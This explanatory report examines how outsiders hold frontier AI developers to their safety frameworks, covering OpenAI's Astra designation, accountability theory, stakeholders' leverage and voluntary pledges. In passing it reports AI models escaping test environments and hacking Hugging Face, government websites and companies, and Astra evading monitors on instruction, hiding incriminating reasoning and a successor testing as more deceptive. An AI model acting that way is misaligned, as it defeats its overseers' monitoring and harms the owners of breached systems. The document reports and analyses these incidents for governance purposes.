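# Outside Accountability for the Safety Frameworks of Frontier AI Developers

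## What are safety frameworks, and what is outside accountability for them?

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models among the most capable of their time. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI are the best known. All five have published a safety framework, a document explaining how the company will assess and limit severe risks from its models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

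A developer writes its own safety framework, tests its own models against it and decides whether the results permit a release. Outside accountability is the duty, or the pressure, to explain those choices to outsiders who can question them, judge them and impose consequences.

### What a framework contains: the case of Astra

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI for the first time placed one of its models, Astra, in the top tier of its framework. The framework covers three areas of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each area has a High and a Critical threshold. A model that reaches the High threshold makes an existing route to severe harm significantly easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before releasing it. A model that reaches the Critical threshold creates an unprecedented route to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards while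 it is still developing the model, even if it doesn't plan to release it.

In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if it can do either of two things. The first is to find unknown flaws in many well-defended, critical real-world systems and build working attacks on them (zero-day exploits) without human help. The second is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from start to finish, given only a broad goal. OpenAI worries that one person with such a model could hack military or industrial systems, or OpenAI itself.

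To find out whether a model has reached that threshold, OpenAI runs automated tests, each with a score fixed in advance that indicates a possible crossing. It can add what it calls deep dives, such as attacks by human experts or studies by outside evaluators. The company tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best tools available, to learn what a determined attacker could extract. It treats the result as a lower bound. Under the framework, the final decision rests on a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, not on the scores alone.

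On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the further tests that followed. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the test material might have leaked into the training data, so it built a new set of 20 serious and more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In sessions led by human experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer once the browser opened a single file. On 1 September, OpenAI declared that Astra met the Critical threshold.

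The safeguards were the weakest part of the written framework. For a Critical model, the 2025 text contains little more than an instruction to halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had expected to update the document before any model reached the Critical level. It announced a rewrite on 18 August, eleven days after conceding that Astra might already be at that level.

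In the meantime, OpenAI paused only some of its frontier training, for two weeks. This was the first time it had paused any AI development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). It did so partly because of a separate incident in July, when unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Smaller-scale work then went on under stricter controls, but OpenAI held back its largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) until 28 August.

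OpenAI also strengthened Astra's defences and added monitoring. In tests where attackers try to trick a model into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the new classifiers sample every token (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), are meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes, and add roughly 20% to the computing bill. OpenAI had not been running this monitoring on the model that broke into Hugging Face.

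The company released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating reasoning and that it sometimes succeeds when testers instruct it to evade OpenAI's monitors. The company still judged that the safeguards together "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but it has not published a figure for what counts as sufficient.

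An internal committee of OpenAI leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the test results and safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, then makes the decision. The same leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and may decide without consulting them. Under the framework, the group has no power to "filibuster". The board can reverse a decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, urged OpenAI in its scorecard, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), to end its leadership's power to override the advisory group.

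### From the first policy to the frameworks now in force

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed such frameworks in 2023. Anthropic (2026) dates the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy to 19 September that year, and OpenAI followed on 18 December with a trial version of its own framework. In May 2024, at an international summit in Seoul, sixteen companies pledged to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

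METR found that all twelve frameworks it reviewed describe safeguards for released models, but only nine define capability thresholds and only eight set conditions for halting development. All twelve also address accountability, but METR counts stated intentions, including plans for purely internal oversight, so a framework can be counted without committing its developer to outside accountability.

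The table gives the latest versions for Anthropic and OpenAI, and those in METR's survey of December 2025 for the other three.

| Developer | Framework | Dangers covered |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by misaligned AI; automated research |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025; rewrite under way since August 2026) | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattack; AI self-improvement |
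| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.0 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; manipulation; automated AI research; misalignment |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | Cyberattack; chemical and biological weapons |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | Malicious use, including cyberattack and weapons of mass destruction; loss of control |

These differences affect which models cross a threshold. A model with Astra's hacking skills crosses one at OpenAI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no threshold for cyberattack, although METR listed cyber operations among the subjects of the 2025 version.

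The documents also change quickly. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and had revised the new text four times by July. Anyone holding a developer to its framework must first establish which version applied at the time. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for its internal practice.

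Laws often use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model, to determine which developers they cover. Lawmakers write it as a power of ten, such as 10^26, which is a hundred million billion billion. Developers can calculate it before training starts, and outsiders can estimate it from the number of chips and how long they ran, so it is much easier to apply than a test of what the model can do.

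Training compute is a cruder guide to danger than capability tests, because better methods get more out of the same number of operations. In one of Anthropic's illustrations, a threefold increase in compute and a threefold gain in efficiency make a ninefold "effective" increase, but a plain count of operations would rise only threefold. OpenAI observed in its 2025 framework that advances in reasoning can bring new capabilities without as much training as before. So compute can serve as a first filter for which companies a rule should cover, but it cannot replace the capability tests inside a framework.

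### What accountability means

People often use "accountable" to mean little more than open or well behaved. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, complained that the word had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed a narrower use. Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens wrote about the institutions of the European Union, but the definition fits a company just as well.

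A developer might promise, as OpenAI does in its framework, to publish the scope of its testing, the results for each dangerous capability and its reasons for going ahead whenever it makes a major release. It might then launch a new flagship model and publish none of this.

The actor is the developer. Many people inside the company may have contributed to the failure, from the engineers who ran late to the executive who kept the launch date. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. An outside forum can avoid this problem by treating the company as a single actor, so it doesn't have to work out whose fault the omission was.

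The forum has to be a specific person or body, such as a court, a regulator, or a legislative committee that calls the company in for a hearing. General annoyance on social media does not qualify.

The next element is the duty to explain, which can rest on a statute or a contract. Bovens also accepts informal and self-imposed duties, such as a voluntary audit. A promise in a safety framework starts out as self-imposed, but the law can make it binding. California, for example, now requires large frontier developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. The explanation must also address the conduct at issue, so a press release about how well a model writes code would not answer a question about a missing report.

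The forum is most useful when it questions the company. It can ask whether the tests happened, when they finished, and who saw the results before the launch. If the company decided that this was not a "major" release, the forum can ask who made that decision and on what grounds. If the forum cannot obtain documents, it will have to take most of the answers on trust.

The committee then judges the developer's conduct. It might accept that publication would have exposed a dangerous flaw, or it might find that the developer broke its word without good reason.

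The last element is the possibility of consequences, such as a fine, a lost contract or a public reprimand. The forum need not impose them itself. Bovens gives the example of audit offices, which expose waste but leave it to parliaments to act. Scholars disagree about whether possible consequences are necessary, and some consider reporting and debate sufficient. Bovens thinks they are necessary because they distinguish being held to account from volunteering information. But he deliberately chose a looser word than "sanctions", and bad publicity can be enough. A newspaper can therefore act as a forum for an AI developer, though a weak one. If the company can ignore the reporter's questions without consequences, it is not being held to account.

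This is also why transparency is not accountability. If the developer had published its report on time, anyone could have read it, but nobody would have had the right to ask a follow-up question. OpenAI's account of Astra, for example, discloses the 91.5% refusal rate, but a reader who asks what was in the other 8.5% has no right to an answer. Publication still matters a great deal, because a forum needs information to question the developer.

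Responsibility is a duty that a person or company holds, whether or not anyone checks. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its own record under the first Responsible Scaling Policy and published four shortfalls. For instance, it had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. The company concluded that each lapse posed minimal risk. It also extended the testing interval from three months to six, to avoid rushed work. The disclosure was candid, and the reasoning may well have been sound. But Anthropic was judging its own conduct, and no outsider had standing to ask whether the longer interval was a good remedy or merely a convenient one.

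Bovens also distinguishes accountability from control. Control is broader and includes any power to direct what someone does, such as an order or a financial incentive. It counts as accountability only when the actor must also explain itself.

### Forums inside and outside the company

Much of what developers call accountability happens inside the company. Bovens describes organisations as chains in which people in the middle are both actors and forums. OpenAI's chief executive, for example, is a forum for the staff who report test results and an actor before the board. Other internal forums include safety committees and internal audit teams. An unusual one is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that Anthropic created to help govern the company. The Trust receives every Risk Report, Anthropic's periodic account of the dangers its models pose and the safeguards in place.

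The strengths of internal forums are that they can see confidential material and act before a release. Anthropic shares unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees and lets staff report breaches of the policy anonymously. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee supposedly has an effective right of approval, including the power to halt releases.

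Internal oversight bodies are weak because they depend on the company they are meant to check. Management often appoints their members and can reorganise the company around them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks, in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Outsiders have no right to inspect the company to find out which account is correct.

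External forums are outside the developer's chain of command. The clearest examples are courts, legislatures, regulators and independent auditors. Journalists, customers and campaign groups can also act as forums, though Bovens notes that they often lack any power to judge or punish.

A reviewer hired by the company falls somewhere in between. Anthropic plans to commission a review of its procedures about once a year, and to have outside experts review its Risk Reports in certain circumstances. These reviews have different purposes. A compliance review checks whether the developer did what its framework says, while an adequacy review checks whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough to keep the risk acceptable.

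Astra raises both questions. A compliance reviewer would ask whether pausing some training runs satisfied an instruction to halt further development. An adequacy reviewer would ask whether it is safe to rely on monitors that the model can sometimes evade. Before the release, OpenAI said it would ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to evaluate Astra's hacking ability (Help Net Security, *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). Such tests can show how dangerous the model is, but they would not answer the compliance question and would only partly answer the adequacy question.

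## Who demands outside accountability, and what gives them leverage?

OpenAI chose the outsiders who tested Astra before its release, and no law required it to use any. Like those testers, most people who want developers to answer for their safety frameworks can only make requests that the company is free to refuse, but a few have more power.

| Who is asking | What they want | What they can do if a developer refuses |
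|---|---|---|
| Members of the US Congress | Testing before release, independent audits or a pause | Hold hearings, subpoena documents, pass laws |
| The US president | Voluntary commitments; control over who uses the models | Restrict exports, withdraw government business |
| State attorneys general | Compliance with state law | Sue |
| Governments elsewhere | Early access to models; international guarantees | Complain in public, regulate their own markets |
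| Employees | Freedom to speak, a slower pace, better safety practice | Object internally, resign, go public |
| Researchers and campaigners | Access, disclosure, firmer commitments | Publish, campaign, sometimes sue |
| Investors | Sound governance and honest disclosure | Decline to buy, sell, vote, sue over false statements |
| Business customers and insurers | Useful products; limited losses | Buy elsewhere; refuse cover |
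| The public | Protection from harm | Vote, stop using a product |

### Governments with power over the developers

At a hearing on 11 June 2026, Mark Warner, the vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, argued on national security grounds for mandatory testing of cutting-edge models before release. He said the head of the military's Cyber Command had told him that Anthropic's Mythos model broke into almost all of its classified systems within hours. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* traces the remark to an internal exercise in which security testers reportedly used Mythos against the National Security Agency's own networks. The journalist who first printed the quotation later regretted leaving out caveats. The exercise still supports Warner's argument, though less strongly than the quotation does.

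Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, wants to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*. Other members of Congress, from both parties, back the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits of the largest developers' models. That bill would let development continue, so it competes with Sanders's proposal.

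If a company refuses outside evaluation, Congress can summon its executives, subpoena its documents or make evaluation a legal requirement. Only a law would bind developers permanently. No such law existed at the start of October 2026, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Even the European Union's AI Act only recommends outside evaluation.

The president can act faster. Donald Trump has dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "HOAX" and prefers the voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House in September. Yet on 12 June, three days after Anthropic released its Fable 5 model to the public, his administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, from using the company's newest models. Anthropic said it could comply only by suspending access for every customer. The administration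 has also pressed Anthropic to drop some of its restrictions on military use of its models. That dispute was still in court in November, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). The outsider with the most power over Anthropic has therefore used it to demand both tighter control and fewer restrictions, but not to make the company follow its safety framework.

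State attorneys general have narrower powers, but they can take a developer to court. California's attorney general enforces the state law that requires large frontier developers to follow their published frameworks. The attorneys general of California and Delaware also had extra leverage over OpenAI, because they supervise charities and OpenAI began as one. In October 2025 they let it restructure on conditions that included keeping its safety committee's power to halt releases. They have no equivalent leverage over Anthropic, which has been a business from the start.

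### Governments and people elsewhere

Britain's AI Security Institute is one of the most experienced government testers of AI models, but it depends on the companies' goodwill because no British law entitles it to see a model. The Financial Times reported that the institute received no access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. In City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, the Cabinet Office replied that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic and that "no country can tackle" the risks "alone". Parliament could make testing a condition of selling in Britain, but until it does, a developer that refuses access faces only bad press.

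The United Nations has even less leverage. It cannot inspect or fine companies, so in September its human rights chief, Volker Türk, urged governments to put "cast-iron guarantees" around the safety of AI.

People outside the United States have the fewest options for demanding accountability. In September Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, revealed that OpenAI agents had hacked Australian and American government websites. Australians cannot vote for the Congress that might regulate OpenAI, and their government did not choose to take part in the company's tests. The direct victims of such hacks may be just as quiet, since any demands they made were in private. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three organisations during security tests, but it declined to name them, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

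Chinese scholars also scrutinise frontier AI developers. On 4 June Anthropic called on the world's major laboratories to slow down or pause frontier model development. Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) examined whether this call was connected to the company's reported filing for a stock market listing only days earlier. A member of Congress who asked Anthropic the same question would be more likely to get an answer.

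### Employees

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a "right to warn". They argued that staff were among the few people able to hold developers to account, but that confidentiality agreements kept them quiet. Ordinary whistleblower laws gave them little help because those laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks involved nothing illegal. The signers asked companies to stop enforcing contracts that forbid criticism, to open an anonymous channel to boards, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish staff who went public after other channels had failed.

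*What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, alleges that Anthropic also put concealed non-disparagement clauses into severance agreements and backed off only after the public criticised OpenAI for doing the same.

Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic in seven posts on X on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) quotes the posts at length. Coxon accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" and asked the laboratories to coordinate, if necessary through "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

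He had joined Anthropic earlier in the year because of its reputation for safety, and he found its efforts sincere. He did not accuse the company of breaking its framework. But he had concluded that no company could responsibly build AI that outperforms people at most tasks without government intervention or a slowdown across the industry. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* relays this explanation, which he gave to the Wall Street Journal. A flawless compliance review would therefore not answer his objection. Even an adequacy review of one company would answer only part of it, because he thinks competition makes compromises on safety inevitable.

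The blogger paddo (2026) reported in *I Agree With Jacob* that the thread had drawn 169 million views by 13 September. That was 28 times the audience for the 2024 resignation of Jan Leike, who had helped lead safety work at OpenAI. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly called Coxon correct. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him". Amodei then published a plan under which Anthropic would keep building.

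Before leaving OpenAI, David Robinson helped draft its Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier releases, according to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*. In The Atlantic on 3 October, he wrote that OpenAI's practice of releasing a model, finding problems and strengthening the safeguards makes periodic failures inevitable, and that the failures grow as the models improve. He wanted developers to run more like nuclear plants or busy airports, with layers of backup and slower planning.

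Robinson, quoted in Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, says companies should rely more on safety experts from other fields. He also says that before they build significantly more capable systems, they need new science to ensure that models behave safely when nobody is watching. He thinks stronger incentives must come from outside the companies. His view carries weight because he spent three and a half years trying to supply those incentives from the inside, though he also acknowledged hiring a public relations firm. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to, and that it is expanding its work with outside evaluators.

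Staff who stay may have more influence over any single release than staff who leave. On 28 September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns. The company's head of safety systems reportedly said that the model had done poorly on alignment tests and was more deceptive. After they left, Robinson and Coxon could no longer see new results. But objecting from inside works only if managers listen, and staff have reason to be careful. Around the same time, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had mishandled sensitive information.

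Signing alongside many others gives employees some protection. On 28 July, the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list of signers of *Pacing the Frontier*, an employee statement. The list had 1,134 entries, including 533 from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI. Even with so many signers, 267 people signed anonymously.

### Researchers and campaigners

Outside researchers mostly ask for access and time. They base these requests on their expertise, but have little to bargain with. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed to evaluate Astra in five business days and got only four. According to a standard that several evaluation groups have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio cut the scope of its work and published the details. It could have refused to test the model, but the model would then have been released with one fewer check.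 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the 2024 letter, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

Researchers and journalists are more effective when they don't need permission. Transluce independently traced the hacking of the government websites to OpenAI's agents. Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a security test in May, but Google disclosed this only in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. Neither Transluce nor the newspaper could impose a penalty, but both brought out facts that the developers had not volunteered.

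Campaigners sought publicity on a larger scale on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signers declare that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". They accuse Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, and of using its reputation for safety to court investors, employees and the public. They single out Anthropic because, in their view, its rivals are also racing to build such AI but don't claim to be the safe company.

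At least 80 prominent people signed at first, and the total had passed 1,000 by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AISN #86*. The signers include the Nobel-winning economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and three mathematicians who won the Fields Medal. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, who wants AI development to slow down, signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to speed it up. Most of the listed signers give affiliations in North America or Europe, with rare exceptions such as Baburam Bhattarai, a former prime minister of Nepal.

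The organisers made three charges, set out by Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*:

- Anthropic warns the public about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the work of building better ones, but sells it to investors as an advantage. The share filing bears this out. According to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*, it describes a "virtuous cycle" in which each Claude model helps to build the next.
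- Anthropic weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy in February by dropping its commitments to pause on its own if safeguards fell short. The change is a matter of record, and Anthropic defends it.
- Anthropic lobbied to weaken AI safety bills, in California and New York according to the organisers. Amodei disputes much of this. He says Anthropic argued for a stronger version of California's law than the one that passed.

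Anthropic did not immediately respond when The National asked about the statement. But Amodei had answered much the same argument in October, in a reply to Nathan Calvin, a campaigner for AI regulation, which the blogger thezvi reprinted. He listed decisions that had cost Anthropic money, such as holding back its Mythos-class models from February to June while it strengthened their defences, and keeping biological safeguards so strict that scientists complain about them. He conceded that Anthropic could have handled some matters better, including a draft bill it had sent to Congress, but defended the changes to its scaling policy as necessary flexibility.

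The two sides agree on more of the facts than the statement's tone suggests, but they disagree about whether a cautious company does more good as a leading developer than by staying out of the race. Amodei calls his strategy a "race to the top", in which Anthropic shows that responsible development is possible and so raises the standard for everyone. The dropped pause commitments are awkward for that argument, because a rival can copy a firm promise more easily than good judgement. But no rival had to match the promise while it stood, and a company that paused alone might have lost its influence.

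The signers urged people to "reject" Anthropic's attempt to amass power, but did not ask the company for an audit, a policy change or anything else it could accept or refuse. Some of them wanted AI developed faster and others slower, so they were unlikely to agree on a remedy. Tegmark warned investors, who do have leverage, that they were risking "the lives of their loved ones", but Anthropic raised $81 billion the next day.

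The Center for AI Safety says safety researchers had criticised Anthropic so little before because the company's leaders built most of the field and are roughly its only funder, so critics fear for their grants and careers. The Center has an interest in this argument, and "only funder" is probably too strong. But Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and the company's listing has made those shares far easier to turn into grants.

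Other campaigners have gone to court, where a developer must respond. On 12 November four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. They quote leading figures at all five companies on the dangers of AI and ask the court to stop what they call an "unlawful path to disaster". If the judge lets the case proceed, the plaintiffs could demand internal documents, which petitioners can't do. First they will have to persuade the court that it can act on a harm that hasn't happened yet.

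### Investors, insurers and customers

The listing gave Anthropic new people to answer to. Mark Levine, New York City's comptroller, had urged it to wait, and Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO* lists governance, safety and the pace of development among his concerns. In a letter to Amodei on 14 October, described in Al Bayan's *المراقب المالي لنيويورك يحذر من إضعاف حقوق المساهمين في طرح «أنثروبيك»*, he argued from the city's financial interest, since its pension funds might hold the shares for decades. Within days Anthropic had opened talks with him, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic reaches out to NYC Comptroller ahead of its IPO* (2026). SOC Investment Group, which presses companies on behalf of shareholders, also urged caution. The listing went ahead five weeks after Levine's letter.

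A pension fund can refuse to buy shares, but in a popular offering other buyers will take its place. Once it owns shares it can vote, but if founders keep control of the votes, other shareholders can do little besides sell or complain. In the New York City Comptroller's *NYC Comptroller Levine, State Comptroller DiNapoli, and CalPERS CEO Marcie Frost* (2026), three officials responsible for more than $1 trillion in public pension money objected to the planned governance of SpaceX, the parent of xAI, calling it the most favourable to management ever brought to US public markets at that scale.

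Securities law gives investors stronger leverage. A listed company must disclose its material risks, and shareholders can sue over false statements, so a safety claim that once risked only embarrassment can now lead to damages. Anthropic's lawyers presumably had this in mind. The company's prospectus warns of widespread harm and says the company "may" slow or stop development if the risks exceed its safeguards. That wording would make it very hard for investors to prove that the company had broken a commitment.

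*Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (2026), an opinion piece in The Korea Times, proposes building on this. It draws on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires managers to assess their own financial controls and, at many public companies, requires an independent auditor to check the assessment. A similar rule could cover critical AI safety controls. Claude writes more than 90% of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems, so investors have good reason to ask who supervises it. Such a rule would create something close to a regular, legally enforceable compliance review. But shareholders care about losses to the company. If a model helped an attacker shut down a hospital in another country, the patients would suffer most of the harm, and the share price might recover within a week.

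Insurers could ask harder questions than shareholders do, because they can refuse coverage or require an outside audit as a condition of it. Like shareholders, though, they would price only the losses for which a court might hold the company liable.

Business customers can take their money elsewhere, but they don't always use that power to demand caution. In his reply to Calvin, Amodei said that biologists joke about how restrictive Claude's safeguards are and that competitors advertise looser ones to win business from Anthropic. The US military, another customer, also wanted fewer restrictions. A bank that fears a rogue agent in its own systems might want stricter safeguards, but it would be asking for them to protect itself.

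### The public

Coxon's thread drew 169 million views, but the count doesn't show whether the viewers want outside testing, a ban or neither. Ordinary people can stop using a product, but that doesn't protect them from other people's use of it. Most of the severe harms in safety frameworks would fall on people whether or not they had ever used a chatbot.

The public's strongest sanction is the vote, which affects developers only through officials. Politicians noticed the public mood before the November midterm elections. *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that Democratic governors were "rushing to show they're taking the warnings seriously". The companies noticed too. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, thinks their calls for caution were partly meant to win over investors before the political climate changed.

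### The developers themselves

Calls for outside accountability have become quite specific. In June 2026 Amodei argued that the government should have the power to block model releases. In a September essay he called for embedded evaluators and for mandatory testing by government agencies or third parties they license. Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. On 15 September Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, endorsed the independent audits in the FRONTIER Act. This was the first time the company had backed a federal mandate of this kind, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

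People suspected that this was a commercial manoeuvre before any of these proposals appeared. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's lead official on AI, accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning that it was using fear to obtain rules that suited it. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that the company's leaders "aren't faking it". Coxon, who had every reason to expose a pretence, wrote that the fear inside the companies "is not a marketing stunt". In late November, after the listing was complete and Anthropic had received the money, Amodei delayed the training of its next model by at least six weeks. He would have had little reason to do that if the company had used caution only to sell shares.

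People who sincerely want oversight can still prefer to choose their own examiner. Rolfes thinks safety rules could serve the largest companies as a "moat" against smaller rivals. Conrad Stosz, now at Transluce, used to lead the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal agency that already tests some models. He told the Associated Press that the companies were not asking for more oversight from that agency, but proposing to set their own terms for audits and choose their own evaluators. That is a little unfair to Amodei, whose essay allows for testing by government agencies, but it fairly describes what the companies have arranged so far. In September Anthropic brought in the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture also helps Anthropic sell its tools to businesses, and neither company's press release addressed the possible conflict of interest.

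Coxon asked for a halt, and within weeks the companies were offering audits. Kokotajlo, who had counselled Coxon before Coxon's resignation, thinks the offer serves to "dissipate and redirect" the political will that the resignation had built up. Even good outside checks can do that, because they address whether a company is building AI carefully and leave aside whether it should be building it yet. Amodei holds that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, so from his point of view audits are the serious response.

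The best evidence of what Anthropic wants is a draft federal bill that it shared with a few congressional offices and that later reached the press. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could ask a federal court to block a model with dangerous capabilities and poor safeguards, citing an independent evaluator's assessment. That would be a real sanction, and a company that wanted only friendly checks would have left it out. But the draft would also have overridden much state law. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, the blogger thezvi objected that the federal standard was too weak to justify overriding those laws. According to thezvi, one of Calvin's complaints was that the draft seemed to set an enormously high bar for blocking a model.

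Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the bill as a first attempt to put its ideas into legal language. He promised to make it clearer that states would keep a role in setting standards for independent evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut a model down. The evaluator standards determine who is independent enough to evaluate developers, and Anthropic offered to clarify the states' role in setting them only after outsiders had read a draft meant for a handful of offices.

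## What do laws and public pledges require developers to show outsiders?

Anthropic's draft bill was only a proposal, but frontier developers have already signed three sets of voluntary pledges: the Seoul commitments of 2024, and the White House accord and the Paris Call of 2026. California, New York and the European Union have each passed a binding law. These pledges and laws differ most in who gets to see the information, which may be the public, a government office or only the company's own board.

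### The Seoul commitments

The companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025. Each framework had to name the thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable without adequate safeguards, and explain what the company would do if a model reached one. The signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds. Neither of the 2026 pledges commits a company to hold back a model.

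The disclosure terms are looser. Signatories agreed to be open about how they carry out the commitments, unless openness would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society. They should share further detail with trusted bodies, such as their home governments, "as appropriate". They must also explain how outsiders take part in assessing risks, "if at all", so a company could comply by reporting that no outsider does.

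Nobody enforces the commitments. METR counted twelve published frameworks ten months after the Paris deadline, so at least eight of the twenty signatories had missed it. Even so, the commitments did a lot to make publishing a framework normal for developers, and legislators later built on that practice.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six executives: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. Others attended the meeting but did not sign, including Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, and Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar of the software company Palantir (Hindustan Times, *Multiple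 AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*). Zuckerberg reportedly pitched the idea to Trump at a state dinner and then drafted the text (Stan 2026, *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*).

Under the accord, each company should put four layers of control in place:

1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave, during training and after release. These cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should also ensure that models don't hack into systems in unintended ways.
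2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and sees that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor.

The line about hacking came after Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all disclosed that their models had reached beyond test environments, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* points out.

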